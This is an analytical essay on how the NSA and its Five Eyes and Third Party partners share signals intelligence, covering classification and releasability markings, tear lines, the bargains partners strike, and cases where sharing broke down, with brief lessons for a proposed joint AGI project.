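A state's rank among the Eyes can vary by subject, and members of an inner group do not always belong to the wider ones. Diagrams usually miss this by showing rings of five, nine and fourteen states. Australia and New Zealand are in the core five, yet they were outside SIGINT Seniors Europe in 2005. Japan declined to join the Pacific group but still received American reconnaissance reports. Switzerland, which was not a Third Party, ranked above France for computer network operations.

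The wider partnerships work more like a hub with spokes, with the NSA at the center. The NSA has a separate agreement with each Third Party, its director chairs both Seniors groups, and it built the networks that carry much of the traffic. Its staff described CENTER ICE as a "hub-and-spoke-based system". When the NSA needs several partners for one task, it forms a group for that task. It also chooses partners for individual jobs. Before asking a partner to help with translation, for example, managers weigh what the agency would gain against the risks, according to NSA's *Foreign Partners as a Linguistic Resource* (2005).

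The hub-and-spoke image is also incomplete, because partners deal with each other as well as with the Americans. They take one another's intercepts from SIGDASYS, vote on new members in the Pacific, and in some cases kept objecting to the joint building that the NSA wanted in Europe. Members of the core had far closer ties than any of the other partners. On this evidence, the arrangement consists of a closely integrated core, around thirty bilateral relationships, and several overlapping groups for particular tasks.

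Rings describe access reasonably well for a single task. In the Afghanistan briefing, the NSA drew up nested levels because everyone there wanted much the same thing (warnings and the location of insurgents) and the agency could vary how much of it each state received and how fast. A joint AGI project would share several different things, so a member's level of access to one need not determine its access to the rest. For instance, a state might use the project's model through hosted access for its own cyber defence without learning anything about how to train it.

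## How is access decided for a single document?

American officials decide access document by document, using a line of markings at the top of each report, so membership of the core or an outer circle does not entitle a state to any particular document. The line might read TOP SECRET//SI//REL TO USA, FVEY, which gives the classification level, the compartment and the states that may have the report (FVEY is the code for the Five Eyes). A reader has to satisfy every part of it. The best public guide to the system is ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), which the office released with redactions in 2021.

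### Level, compartment and need to know

The classification level reflects how much harm a leak would do. American officials mark information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Readers need a clearance at that level or higher. Officials also mark each paragraph, so that a colleague can extract a harmless one from a sensitive report. Under ODNI's *ICD 710*, the directive behind the manual, they are supposed to mark information to maximise sharing while protecting sources and methods.

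A compartment is a restricted set of information open only to people admitted by name, whatever their clearance. Admission requires a formal briefing and a signed non-disclosure agreement, according to ODNI's *ICS 2008-700-1* (2008). Special Intelligence (SI) is the control system for communications intercepts. It contains a smaller category, GAMMA, for highly sensitive intercepts (Electrospaces, 2013).

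A leaked draft briefing sheet, the NSA's *National Initiative Protection Program*, describes a compartment called SENTRY EAGLE, which covered the most sensitive work by the NSA and a military command on attacking and defending computer networks. It had six sub-compartments, and staff joined one or more of them as their jobs required.

The drafters sorted the facts about each subject into four colours. For codebreaking, the sorting went like this:

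- **Green:** press officers could tell the public that the NSA exploited foreign ciphers.
- **Blue:** officials could tell American companies, universities and selected foreign governments that the other four core members helped.
- **Red:** cleared American officials, and foreign governments with authorisation, could have intelligence from a broken cipher if it did not reveal the cipher or the technique.
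- **Black:** only people in the compartment could learn the cipher's weakness, and telling anyone outside the NSA took approval from the top of the programme.

Britain and the United States had drawn a similar line between products and methods in 1946. The other core members could receive many of the products, but no foreign partner could receive all of SENTRY EAGLE. The NSA would give a partner only individual facts that it already shared with that partner.

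Even inside a compartment, a reader must have a need to know, meaning that their current work depends on the information. For SENTRY EAGLE, the NSA's director and the military commander decided who met this requirement. An analyst who worked on foreign ciphers might therefore learn nothing about the NSA's dealings with companies, which belonged to a different sub-compartment.

The NSA also classifies the fact that it works with a particular partner. According to an article reprinted in the agency's newsletter, NSA (2006), most partnerships were Secret, but those with Austria, Israel, Sweden and Taiwan were Top Secret. Austria is neutral by law and had asked for the highest protection. The relationships with the four other core members were unclassified.

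### Which states may have it

Releasability markings name the states allowed to see an item. The strictest is NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". REL TO introduces a list of states, and the item is NOFORN for every state not on the list. The code FVEY replaced the "eyes only" stamp, and ACGU is the code for the Four Eyes, which is the Five Eyes without New Zealand. According to a training pamphlet from the Defense Security Service, a Pentagon agency, officials write the list in a fixed format so that computers can apply it.

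A disclosure officer decides which states go on the list. Under ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, sharing must serve a specific purpose and bring the United States an identifiable benefit. The officer must also judge that the recipient will probably protect the information and not use it against American interests. In exceptional cases, the officer can share with a state whose safeguards are poor if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely leak.

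The directive distinguishes disclosure, which means showing or telling a foreign official something, from release, which means letting that official's government keep a copy. An American officer can therefore show a partner a photograph and take it back.

When nobody has marked an item for foreign release, the core members' habit of sharing by default applies to signals intelligence but not to American secrets in general. In 2006 NSA staff could show Second Party integrees any signals intelligence without a restrictive marking, according to NSA's *What's the Policy on Sharing NOFORN With Second Party Integrees?* (2006). The ODNI manual is stricter about analytic reports across the American agencies. An unmarked classified item created since 28 June 2010 goes to a disclosure officer for a decision, or counts as NOFORN if its distribution is already restricted in some other way. All older unmarked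 items count as NOFORN.

### Originator control

Under originator control, whoever receives a secret may not pass it on without the consent of the state that supplied it. Within the American government, an agency can impose the same rule on other agencies by marking a document ORCON. A recipient may quote an ORCON report only in work that goes to readers the originator has already approved.

When ORCON and REL TO appear together, the named states receive the report but need permission to send it further. Even without ORCON, nobody may pass REL TO material to another foreign state unless the originator agrees. The rule also protects what partners give the Americans. If Britain supplies a report and prohibits further sharing, American officials must mark the British passages NOFORN.

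Each supplier can veto later use of its material, so the largest supplier has a veto over the most material. Electrospaces reports that in March 2025 British defence sources called for a group of four without the United States, to get round an American veto on sharing intelligence with Ukraine.

### The tear line

A tear line separates the sensitive part of a report from a version rewritten for less trusted readers. The name comes from paper reports, whose lower part an officer could tear off and hand over. American officials now also use the term for the rewritten version.

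ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires the rewritten text to give the substance of the original without identifying the source or the method, and to keep its facts and judgements consistent with the original. Writers may leave out compartmented information and any partner information whose use the partner has restricted. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) also requires them to write at the lowest classification that still protects the source.

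Most ORCON reports about threats must come with a tear line. An agency that needs a different version can ask for one and suggest the wording. The originator normally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and must justify a refusal. When an unevaluated report names a possible target in the United States, the tear line must be unclassified and indicate how credible the source is. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Department of Homeland Security then pass such warnings to local police.

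### How databases apply the marks

A disclosure officer can read a finished report before it goes abroad, but a large database holds too many intercepts for anyone to read them all. The NSA addresses this in a directive on Second Party access, which it first issued in 2009 and revised in 2013 and 2015. Under the 2015 version, which Kim and Perlin quote, staff from the other core members may use an NSA database or data set only if everything in it is marked as releasable to their country or the system can restrict them to the items that are.

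Partner staff who work from their own agencies have to register, take training and accept audits. Integrees have to list the databases they have used.

The directive also covers collections that nobody has evaluated for intelligence value or minimized to protect Americans. Kim and Perlin ask how the NSA can restrict such material in practice. The mark on an unread intercept presumably depends on where or against whom the agency collected it. The NSA might therefore share a call that it would have withheld after review, or withhold one that it would have shared.

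The filter also depends on the people who run the computers. In 2006 the NSA barred integrees from administering its systems or holding privileged accounts. The rule did not cover Americans with the same powers, including Snowden.

Third Parties have less direct access to the data. The NSA did not even release its manual on access to raw-intercept databases, *United States Signals Intelligence Directive USSID CR1610*, to them, although staff could request a shareable version. For military coalitions, the Americans often built a separate network for each group of states and put only releasable material on it. Electrospaces lists one for Japan, one for South Korea, one for the Philippines and one for more than 80 states with troops in Afghanistan. Separate networks are simple to guard, but someone has to copy each useful item onto every network where it belongs.

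### One intercept, five versions

This example is invented but based on the American rules. On a Tuesday, the NSA reads a message sent on an app whose users think it is secure. The sender, in Rotterdam, tells a friend that four of them will drive a blue van onto the 8 a.m. ferry in Seattle on Friday, carrying chemicals from a dealer in Osaka. The NSA can read the message because the company behind the app has secretly helped it.

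| Readers | What they receive | What the NSA removes | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compartment | The full message, the phone numbers, the app's name and the company's role | Nothing | These readers maintain the access and judge its reliability |
| Five Eyes | The full message and the phone numbers | The app's name and the company's role | Partners can search their own intercepts without knowing the method, and one leak could end the access |
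| Fourteen Eyes | A summary of the plot, with the sender's name and city | The exact words, the phone numbers and the time of the message | Members could use these details to work out which app the NSA reads |
| Japan, as a bilateral partner | A report that a dealer in Osaka has sold chemicals for an attack in the United States this week | The sender, Rotterdam, the van and the ferry | Japan can find the dealer without them, and wider knowledge could endanger the Dutch investigation |
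| Seattle police | An unclassified warning of a possible attack on Friday's 8 a.m. ferry with a blue van | The sender, the dealer, and any sign of an intercept or a foreign partner | Thousands of officers may read it, and they need only enough to stop the van |

The first version might be marked TOP SECRET//SI-G//ORCON/NOFORN, where G stands for GAMMA. Because it is an ORCON report about a threat, it would normally need a tear line, and the police warning can serve as one. The Five Eyes version might carry the marking quoted at the start of this section.

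The five versions can't simply be ranked from least to most detailed. The police learn about the van and the ferry, while Japan learns about the dealer instead. The NSA decides how much to reveal about its source largely by how much it trusts the reader, and it chooses which facts about the plot to send based on the reader's job. The Dutch service has to find the sender, so it could reasonably ask for the phone number, which the other European members don't receive.

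Even a carefully rewritten warning can expose its source. If officers stop a blue van at the right ferry, the plotters may guess that someone read their message. A vaguer warning would protect the source better but might leave the police unable to act. The police also cannot check the intercept, so they depend on the agency's label. Under the rules, the agency may use "potentially credible" if it has a basis for judging the source credible, and "undetermined" if it has too little information to judge.

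### When marks keep too much from allies

The marking rules make it easy to restrict a document too much. If one paragraph on a page may be shown to Japan and another is marked NOFORN, the whole page is NOFORN. When paragraphs have different lists of states, only the states on every list may see the whole page. Officials also have an incentive to be cautious, since a leak can end a career while an ally's missed warning may never come to light. Allies cannot count the material they never see, so nobody can say with confidence how much useful material they lose.

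Both the ODNI and the NSA have written rules against the problem. Under the ODNI directive on disclosure, agencies must limit restrictive markings to the minimum and separate what they can share from what they cannot. They should normally answer a request for foreign release within seven working days and must justify a refusal in writing. If two agencies disagree, the Director of National Intelligence decides. These rules help most when someone in the American government knows that an item exists and asks on an ally's behalf.

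The NSA tried to influence how staff first marked a document. To show an integree a NOFORN item, staff needed the originating office's approval, and the integree's supervisor had to record the release. The policy office told staff that these records were deliberately hard to keep, both to stop them releasing such items lightly and to remind them to choose the widest suitable marking from the start. The approach is sensible, but a busy analyst might respond by sharing nothing, since that requires no paperwork.

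### When originator control blocks oversight

Originator control can keep material from the people who are supposed to oversee the agencies. Suppose a Canadian agency holds an American report and a Canadian inspector wants to read it. If the agency treats the inspector as a third party, the Americans can decide whether the inspector sees it.

The United States has partly solved this problem for Congress. An agency can mark a report ORCON-USGOV, a variant of the marking that approves it in advance for the executive branch and the congressional intelligence committees. The approval for Congress covers analytic products but not raw intelligence. The ODNI manual also forbids using the variant on GAMMA material, so the committees' access to the most sensitive intercepts is less certain.

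Judges elsewhere have reached different answers. A German parliamentary inquiry asked for the lists of search terms, such as phone numbers and email addresses, that the NSA had given Germany's foreign intelligence service. The government refused because the Americans had not consented. In October 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court sided with the government because releasing the lists could have harmed cooperation with foreign agencies.

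In May 2020 the same court took a firmer line in a case about the foreign intelligence service's surveillance abroad, requiring Germany to design its oversight bodies and its agreements with foreign services so that those bodies would no longer count as third parties. This is compatible with the earlier ruling, which concerned a parliamentary inquiry whose members might have made the lists public, because the oversight bodies were to be permanent and able to work in secret.

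In February 2010 Britain's Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had detained. Ministers had objected that the intelligence belonged to the United States, but a judge in Washington had weakened that objection by making findings about Mohamed's treatment public. In 2013 Parliament barred courts from ordering the disclosure of intelligence in cases of that kind, which suggests that ministers thought such orders were a real threat to intelligence sharing.

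The strongest argument for originator control is that partners would share less without it, leaving overseers with less to examine. This justifies keeping intelligence out of open court, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a cleared inspector bound by the same secrecy rules as the agency. The German court's 2020 approach is better because it admits the inspector to the circle of authorised readers before any dispute begins. A joint AGI project could do the same by giving its inspectors access under the founding agreement, so that no member could later refuse them by invoking originator control.

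Review bodies from the Five Eyes countries meet in the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council. Its members include the Inspector General of the American intelligence agencies and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office. They compare methods and look for reviews on which the law lets them cooperate. This is useful because an exchange between two agencies can escape full review when each country's overseer sees only half of it.

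The council cannot compel an agency to open its files, and each member depends on its own country's law and on the consent of foreign originators. It cannot replace an inspector with the right to follow a single item across borders. The public does not know all the rules such an inspector would apply. For example, Kim and Perlin could not tell from the released papers what happens to Americans' communications when a partner collects them and passes them back.

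## Why do partners accept less than the core receives?

Most outer partners have accepted rewritten reports and partial access for decades, mainly because the NSA has technology and a worldwide reach that they could not build themselves. The NSA often wants something in return that they already have, such as antennas near Russia or staff who know a rare language. Scholars and NSA officials have also suggested that the Americans may be buying control over their partners, that intelligence officers in different countries may trust one another, or that the terms may survive because few people in the partners' governments know them.

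### What each side gave in 2013

The best evidence is a set of short papers that NSA desk officers wrote in early 2013. Each covers one country under the same headings, including what the NSA provided, what the partner provided and what problems had come up. Of the five countries compared here, New Zealand belongs to the core and the other four are Third Parties.

| Partner | What the NSA gave | What the partner gave |
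|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Raw traffic, processing and reports on shared targets; technical advice; loans of equipment | Intercepts from China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Antarctica, the South Pacific and several countries' diplomats |
| Germany | Hardware and software at German expense; analytic expertise; reports | Satellite intercepts; information on drug trafficking and on threats to troops in Afghanistan; translation from Igbo, a Nigerian language |
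| Norway | Daily counterterrorism reports; help protecting troops in Afghanistan; technical data | Reports on Afghan targets and Russian energy policy; about a fifth of the NSA's intercepts of instrument signals from foreign space systems |
| Sweden | Equipment and training; searches at NSA collection sites | Access to cables carrying Russian communications; radar signals; help with codebreaking |
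| Turkey | Equipment and training; reports, including intelligence on Kurdish militants | Reports on Russian, Georgian and Ukrainian forces; joint use of a direction-finding site |

The paper, as quoted in the New Zealand Herald, lists raw traffic first among the things New Zealand received. The country's agency had long depended on such material. *New Zealand Espionage History*, by Schneier, quotes a press account of an old agency report, according to which the agency's analysts worked mostly on traffic from GCHQ and the NSA in the 1980s.

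Germany's list includes reports but no raw traffic, and the Germans paid for their equipment, according to an NSA (2013) paper on the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The NSA also expected a return when it supplied software. In March 2013 it approved giving XKEYSCORE, a system for searching intercepted internet traffic, to Germany's domestic intelligence service. NSA staff explained in an April memo (NSA, 2013) that the software would let Germany make "unique contributions" to American counterterrorism.

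The NSA's desk officer for Norway credited the small country with about 53% of the 14-state Afghanistan coalition's reporting on Afghan government targets (NSA, 2013). Under the heading for problems, the officer wrote that there were none, perhaps partly out of politeness, since the paper's marking allowed Norwegians to read it.

Sweden's most valuable contribution was the cable access it gave the NSA in 2011. The NSA's desk officer for Sweden wrote in NSA (2013) that the cables supplied unique material on Russian leaders, internal politics and energy. By April 2013 they had yielded 123 intelligence reports that fiscal year, according to the briefing for a Swedish visit, NSA's *SWEDUSA 2013 Strategic Planning Conference (SPC)* (2013). The visitors had asked for news of a joint hacking project, in which Sweden's agency, the FRA, tipped off GCHQ so that a target's connection could be diverted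 to a GCHQ server. Five of 100 attempts had worked. Sweden was also trying out XKEYSCORE, and the project had given the NSA a reason to install it there.

### Turkey's 5,000 fixes

The most lopsided figure in the papers concerns radio direction finding. One direction-finding station can measure only a signal's bearing, which is a line on a map, so analysts need bearings from at least two stations to get a fix, the point where the lines cross and the transmitter probably is. The joint site in the Turkish partnership fed its bearings into CROSSHAIR, the NSA's worldwide direction-finding network.

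According to the NSA (2013) paper on Turkey, the United States and the other core members received about 400,000 fixes a year that used bearings from this site. Turkey received about 5,000 from its own regional use of CROSSHAIR. The desk officer calculated the ratio as 80 to 1 in the core's favour.

Turkey gave away less than the ratio implies. Each of the 400,000 fixes also needed a bearing from somewhere else, so Turkey could not have produced any of them from one station. Many of the transmitters may have been ships or units in which Turkey had little interest. Sharing a fix also does not use it up, so the core's 400,000 did not reduce what Turkey could receive. Still, the Americans could presumably have sent Turkey many more than 5,000 with little difficulty, and they chose a regional limit.

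Turkey also got something that probably mattered more to it, the locations of mobile phones belonging to leaders of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group at war with the Turkish state. The NSA supplied these every six hours, and every hour during an operation in October 2005. According to an NSA document quoted by The Intercept (2014), this help led to the death or capture of dozens of PKK members in a year. The core had no comparable enemy in the region, so the intelligence was worth far more to Turkey than what the Americans gave up by sharing it.

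### Trading unlike goods

In NSA's *What Are We After with Our Third Party Relationships?* (2009), the official who described how formal relationships begin said that partners want American technology and the agency's regional and global reach. The NSA wanted the partners' geography, languages, knowledge of particular targets and warnings of trouble. Economists would call this a gain from trade. Robson (2015) makes the same case about Canada, a core member, which built up its signals intelligence where it had an advantage in geography and analysis and used the results to secure access to allied intelligence.

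The partners' own needs limit this trade. The official in the 2009 interview stressed that partners were trying to meet their own governments' requirements, so outside a crisis the relationship could advance only where those requirements overlapped with American ones. Norway would watch Russia whether or not the NSA asked it to. Sharing the results takes little extra effort and gets Norway counterterrorism reports from parts of the world where it has no antennas.

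Both sides can gain from an exchange without gaining equally. The split depends on how easily each could replace the other, and the NSA has the advantage because it can choose among dozens of partners. According to NSA staff, a survey reported in 2005 found that 24 of them offered 43 languages between them. A partner has no other friendly supplier with the NSA's reach.

If this is right, a partner with something scarce should get better terms, and Sweden did. Few other friendly services could offer cables carrying so much Russian traffic, and Sweden got to test the NSA's search software and take part in joint hacking. A member of an AGI project that brings only money would have less bargaining power, as Japan's experience suggests. Japan hosted at least three NSA bases and paid more than half a billion dollars towards the agency's facilities and operations, according to The Intercept (2017).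 It received surveillance tools and intelligence, but the NSA still spied on Japanese officials.

Trade explains less well who belongs to the core. Norway's contribution in 2013 looks at least as valuable as New Zealand's, yet of the two only New Zealand was in the core, because Britain and the United States had settled its special status by the 1950s and never reopened the list.

### Control in return for help

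The political scientist James Igoe Walsh, in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, calls it defection when a partner withholds information, distorts it or passes it to someone else. States can reduce the risk of defection by adding hierarchy to their agreement. In *Intelligence Sharing for Counter-Insurgency*, Walsh (2008) defines a hierarchy as an arrangement in which a dominant state makes the major decisions and directly manages and oversees what the subordinate state does. Both states can benefit because the dominant state will share more once it can check what happens to the material.

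Some of the NSA's arrangements fit this account. According to an older newsletter article (NSA, 2014), the agency once kept about 40 people in Ankara to provide equipment, maintenance, training and engineering advice. People who maintain a partner's equipment also learn what it can do and how the partner uses it. In Berlin, an NSA analyst worked in the domestic service's headquarters one day a week, partly to advance American requirements.

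New Zealand is a clearer case of control. In 2013 its agency had a version of WARRIORPRIDE, the core members' shared software for spying on computers and phones, that could reach a target in South-East Asia. The New Zealand Herald reports that the agency's authorisation to use the NSA system had lapsed and that it was working to get it back. The agency also spied on Vietnam, a friendly trading partner that posed no threat to New Zealand. American interest probably influenced that choice, but the Herald's reporters go too far in seeing no other explanation, because a trading country has its own uses for Vietnamese diplomatic messages. The agency declined to discuss operations and told The Intercept (2015) that everything it did had explicit authorisation and independent oversight.

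The evidence for hierarchy is weaker among the Third Parties. In May 2012 the NSA gave the BND full responsibility for satellite interception at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, and the equipment and advice it provided were meant to help the Germans run such work independently. A state trying to keep control would have been slower to leave, although tight budgets also contributed to the handover. German privacy law blocked some operations that the NSA wanted, and the NSA could only wait for the Germans to reinterpret it.

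Walsh's argument fits the core better than the outer circles. The other four core agencies let the NSA supervise their access to its databases, and in return they see far more than Third Parties, which accept less supervision.

Hierarchy also protects one side better than the other. Webb, in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, a review of Walsh's book of that name in a CIA journal, observed that Americans usually worry about whether their partners are reliable. After WikiLeaks published large numbers of classified American documents, Webb wondered whether the partners might have the same worry about the United States. Even Britain had such worries. In the NSA's *Visit Précis* (2013), staff preparing for a visit by GCHQ's director that April warned that he might ask how the agency would keep British data from others, such as the Israelis, who could use it in lethal operations.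 Nothing in the paper suggests that GCHQ could inspect the NSA to find out for itself.

### Trust and shared values

In *The social ties that bind*, Pepijn Tuinier (2025) criticises scholars for focusing on transactions and guaranteed returns and seldom examining trust. According to Leiden University's summary, *Friendship crucial in intelligence service cooperation* (2025), his study of intelligence cooperation in the European Union (EU) found that relations between people matter much more than earlier writers assumed. Secrecy can harm ordinary relationships, but it is a basis for trust between intelligence officers. Shared values also matter, as does a sense that each side is willing to grant the other something.

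NSA staff also thought trust was important. According to the 2009 interview, decades-long relationships allowed the agency to share advanced techniques with a proven partner, which might do something politically risky in return. Trust "requires years to build up" and can vanish quickly. On this account, trust lets either side give something now without agreeing on what it will get back or when.

The most striking sign of professional solidarity is in the German paper. The BND had been pressing its government to relax its interpretation of the privacy laws so that it could share more intelligence, and the government had already given the agency more flexibility. On this question, some BND officials evidently agreed more with their American colleagues than with the lawyers in Berlin.

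But time alone does not produce this closeness. By 2013 the NSA had worked with Turkey for more than 50 years, and the desk officer still described it as both a partner and an intelligence target. That double role affected which technologies the Americans thought safe to share. Shared values do not seem essential either. American cooperation with Saudi Arabia's security agencies was growing fast in 2013, despite the two countries' different views of civil liberties.

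Tuinier studied European services, none of which dominates the others as the NSA dominates its partners, so his findings may not fully apply to the NSA's partnerships. They help explain why the Americans let Sweden closer than Turkey, but are less useful for explaining why both countries accepted a lower place than New Zealand's. Norway and Germany trusted the NSA enough to share a great deal with it, but remained Third Parties.

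### Terms that few people know

The 2009 interview also contains a less flattering explanation. The official said that in many partner capitals, few senior people outside the defence and intelligence services were "witting", meaning that they knew of any connection with the NSA. The official was explaining why political quarrels rarely disturbed the relationships, but the point also applies to unequal terms, since ministers cannot object to the terms of an exchange they do not know exists.

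Both sides kept the terms quiet. The NSA classified its relationship with Sweden as Top Secret because of the country's political neutrality, according to a 2006 article in the agency's newsletter (NSA, 2014). The paragraph on Turkey's 5,000 fixes is marked for the Five Eyes only. Turkish officials knew how many fixes they received but had no right to see what the others got from the same site.

Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the officials who negotiated the terms knew at least their own side of them. Norway's intelligence service, for example, had access to its own paper. After Swedish television published documents about Sweden's bargain in December 2013, an FRA spokesman defended it publicly. "We will not give away something without getting anything in return," he said, explaining that Sweden swapped information from its own region for information from places it could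 not easily reach. The quotation comes from the World Socialist Web Site (2013), a partisan outlet that is hostile to the FRA and so had no reason to make the defence sound better than it was.

Politics could affect these relationships even in 2009. The interview mentions a European partner that became much more open about its techniques after voters elected a pro-American president, and another partnership that stalled because the country's regional aims differed from America's. Some governments also wanted the connection for its prestige. The NSA's representative in Japan said in a 2008 interview (NSA, 2008) that foreign officials often valued a perceived "chair at the table", and that American ambassadors had used an offer of closer NSA ties as a bargaining chip. Secrecy seems to have protected unequal terms mostly from scrutiny by legislators and the public. That protection was already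 failing in 2013, when Germany asked for better terms.

### Partners that refused or asked for more

Japan is the best example of a state that judged a group not worth joining. According to NSA staff, it was the only country to turn down an offer to join the Pacific group, because it feared exposure and had "other reasons" that they didn't name. The NSA's representative in Japan described another likely reason in the 2008 interview. Japan treated signals intelligence as its most sensitive programme and shared it reluctantly even inside its own government. It worked well with the NSA alone but disliked larger groups.

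Japan lost little by refusing, since it kept its bilateral exchange. In 2011 it also turned down an American request to tap fibre-optic cables carrying Chinese traffic, citing legal obstacles and a lack of resources, according to a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo relayed in International Business Times' *NSA 'Asked' Japan to Tap China's Communications in Asia-Pacific*.

European resistance in 2013 seems to have concerned a computer network at least as much as the NSA's plan for a permanent joint centre, to which The Intercept connected it. According to the talking points behind The Intercept's account, NSA's *Global Collaboration Environment* (2018), the NSA wanted the European group to move from SIGDASYS, its shared database, to an American-hosted system called the Global Collaboration Environment. The heads of the agencies were "mostly 'all-in'", and the persistent objections came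 from lower down in the member states' services.

Those staff stood to lose a system that NSA officials, in the same paper, called dated and limited "but sovereign". The officials told the Europeans that the new system would add to what they had, but privately wanted to encourage them to leave SIGDASYS. They discussed a French site with French infrastructure as an alternative to one in Britain, and expected some states to be wary of hosting because those states did not know what the centre would do or whether it would comply with European human rights law. The objectors had not seen the talking points, but their caution was reasonable.

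Germany tried to change its legal position. In August 2013, after Snowden's revelations, Ronald Pofalla, head of Chancellor Angela Merkel's office, announced that the Americans had offered to negotiate an agreement not to spy on each other. The demand became more urgent in October, when Germany learned that the NSA had apparently targeted Merkel's own phone. Negotiations continued into 2014 but produced no such agreement. In February, President Obama said publicly that the United States did not have a no-spy agreement with any country, including Britain, and he repeated this when Merkel visited Washington in May.

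The published texts of the 1946 agreement contain no promise that members won't spy on each other, so Germany was apparently asking for a written guarantee that even the core lacked. The Americans had another reason to refuse, since thirty or so other Third Parties could have asked for the same. Germany went on cooperating without the guarantee. The close working trust between the BND and the NSA had not protected the German head of government from surveillance, and the failure of the talks showed Germans their standing with the Americans more clearly than any of the leaked papers had.

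Core members asked for more as well. GCHQ wanted unsupervised access to data that the NSA collected under Section 702, the American law that lets the agency obtain foreigners' messages from companies in the United States. In April 2013 this was still on what NSA staff called GCHQ's "wish list". The two agencies were finishing an agreement on supervised access, but GCHQ seemed unenthusiastic about it. Outside the core, Saudi Arabia often asked for sensitive technology, and the NSA's desk officer for the country listed these requests as a challenge, according to a summary of the NSA (2013) paper on Saudi Arabia. Partners at every level seem to have thought they could get better terms by asking.

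### What partners keep

A state can accept poor terms more easily if it has kept its own means of collecting intelligence. Norway's signals-intelligence service received a fourfold budget increase, worth about $100 million, to modernise. Norway also had a hacking capability that it revealed to the NSA only in September 2011. The Americans then asked for the resulting reports, and Norway agreed. Keeping the capability to itself at first gave Norway something new to trade.

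A partner can also deal with more than one core member. Under a 1954 division of labour, Sweden exchanged intercepted messages with the Five Eyes through GCHQ until 2004. The NSA then began dealing directly with Sweden's FRA on messages, without first coordinating with the British. This gave Sweden a second supplier, but the NSA and GCHQ promised to keep each other informed of their dealings with the FRA, and the FRA had to resolve any overlap in their requests. These terms made it difficult for Sweden to play one against the other.

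Cooperation among European services is a more independent alternative, and doubts about Washington have made it more attractive. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European army commanders, reported in November that concern about America's commitment to its allies and willingness to share intelligence was bringing European agencies closer together, but named trust as the biggest obstacle. The Europeans would also have to replace the satellites, computing power and global coverage that the NSA currently supplies, so for now their cooperation strengthens their bargaining position more than it replaces American support.

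Finally, partners can leave, since no Third Party agreement could physically prevent a state from shutting down its antennas. But leaving would mean losing everything at once, including warnings of attacks, and few governments would want to answer for that after an attack. Partners have usually limited their cooperation instead. Japan refused to join the Pacific group or take part in the cable taps, and German law kept the BND out of some operations, while the rest of each relationship continued.

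## When does sharing break down?

Intelligence partners seldom stop sharing altogether. Usually one side withholds a particular kind of material because the other has leaked, because it wants to force a change of policy, or because it dislikes what the other might do with the material.

### India's leaks after Mumbai

India accepted an invitation to the Pacific group in mid-2008. That November, gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai and killed 166 people. By then the NSA was giving India selected top-secret material, including interrogation reports and recordings of intercepted calls, according to the newsletters that The Intercept published. Over the next few weeks, India began leaking some of this material. The NSA's desk officer for India complained that "at times it seemed a daily occurrence".

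The NSA responded with warnings and meetings, and when those failed it limited the top-secret material it shared. How long the limits lasted is not public. Less sensitive sharing presumably continued, since India was still in the Pacific group in 2013 and the NSA had analysts posted there. The agency hoped its Indian counterparts would "mature" into the partners it needed.

Once the intelligence became useful in a public dispute, India had a reason to publicise evidence that people in Pakistan had directed the attackers, while the NSA wanted to protect its sources. Grading access by trust worked roughly as intended in this case, because the NSA had chosen what to send and could reduce one category without ending the relationship.

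### Leaks from inside the core

The best-known leaks from the core came from people whom their own governments had cleared.

Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007 and offered to sell secrets. He had access to a computer network shared by the Five Eyes countries, and he passed material from it to Russian military intelligence until police arrested him in January 2012. A Canadian court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Evidence at his sentencing included a warning that allies might withhold intelligence unless Canada tightened its security, but there is no public sign that they did so.

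Edward Snowden had wider access than partner staff because the NSA's filters for them did not cover an American who helped run its computers. In 2016 the US House intelligence committee said he had taken 1.5 million documents. His defenders dispute that figure, and journalists have published only a small fraction of what he gave them.

In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents to Discord, an online chat service. They covered Ukraine's air defences and American eavesdropping on South Korean officials, among other subjects. Some were marked NOFORN, which bars release to foreigners but did not restrict Teixeira, who is American. He needed a clearance to maintain the computers, but he had no need to know what was in the reports. The Pentagon afterwards shortened the distribution lists for some of its daily briefings,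 and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

In the known cases, leaks from the core did far more damage than leaks from the outer circle. India exposed selected intelligence while investigating one attack. Delisle passed intelligence to a hostile state for more than four years, and Snowden revealed how the whole partnership worked. People in the core can do more harm because they have access to more information.

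The known cases are a biased sample, though, because press leaks are noticed quickly and spies may never be discovered. In the 1970s an Australian counterespionage officer, Ian Peacock, sold the Soviet Union secrets that allies had shared with Australia, and he did so for at least five years. He retired normally in 1983, and the public did not learn his name until long after his death in 2006. Outer partners have had suspected spies too, such as the BND officer whom German prosecutors charged in 2023 with passing secrets to Russia. The NSA's complaints about India are public only because Snowden leaked them, and there may be similar unpublished complaints about other partners.

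These cases show that a state's rank is a poor guide to the reliability of each person it clears. They can't show that outer partners are more careful than core members, because grading limited what India could leak, while Snowden faced no comparable limit.

### New Zealand after the nuclear-ship ban

In February 1985 New Zealand's prime minister, David Lange, turned away the American destroyer USS Buchanan. His government had banned nuclear-armed ships, and the US Navy would not say whether any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut off much of the military intelligence it supplied to New Zealand. In 1986 it also suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, their security treaty with Australia.

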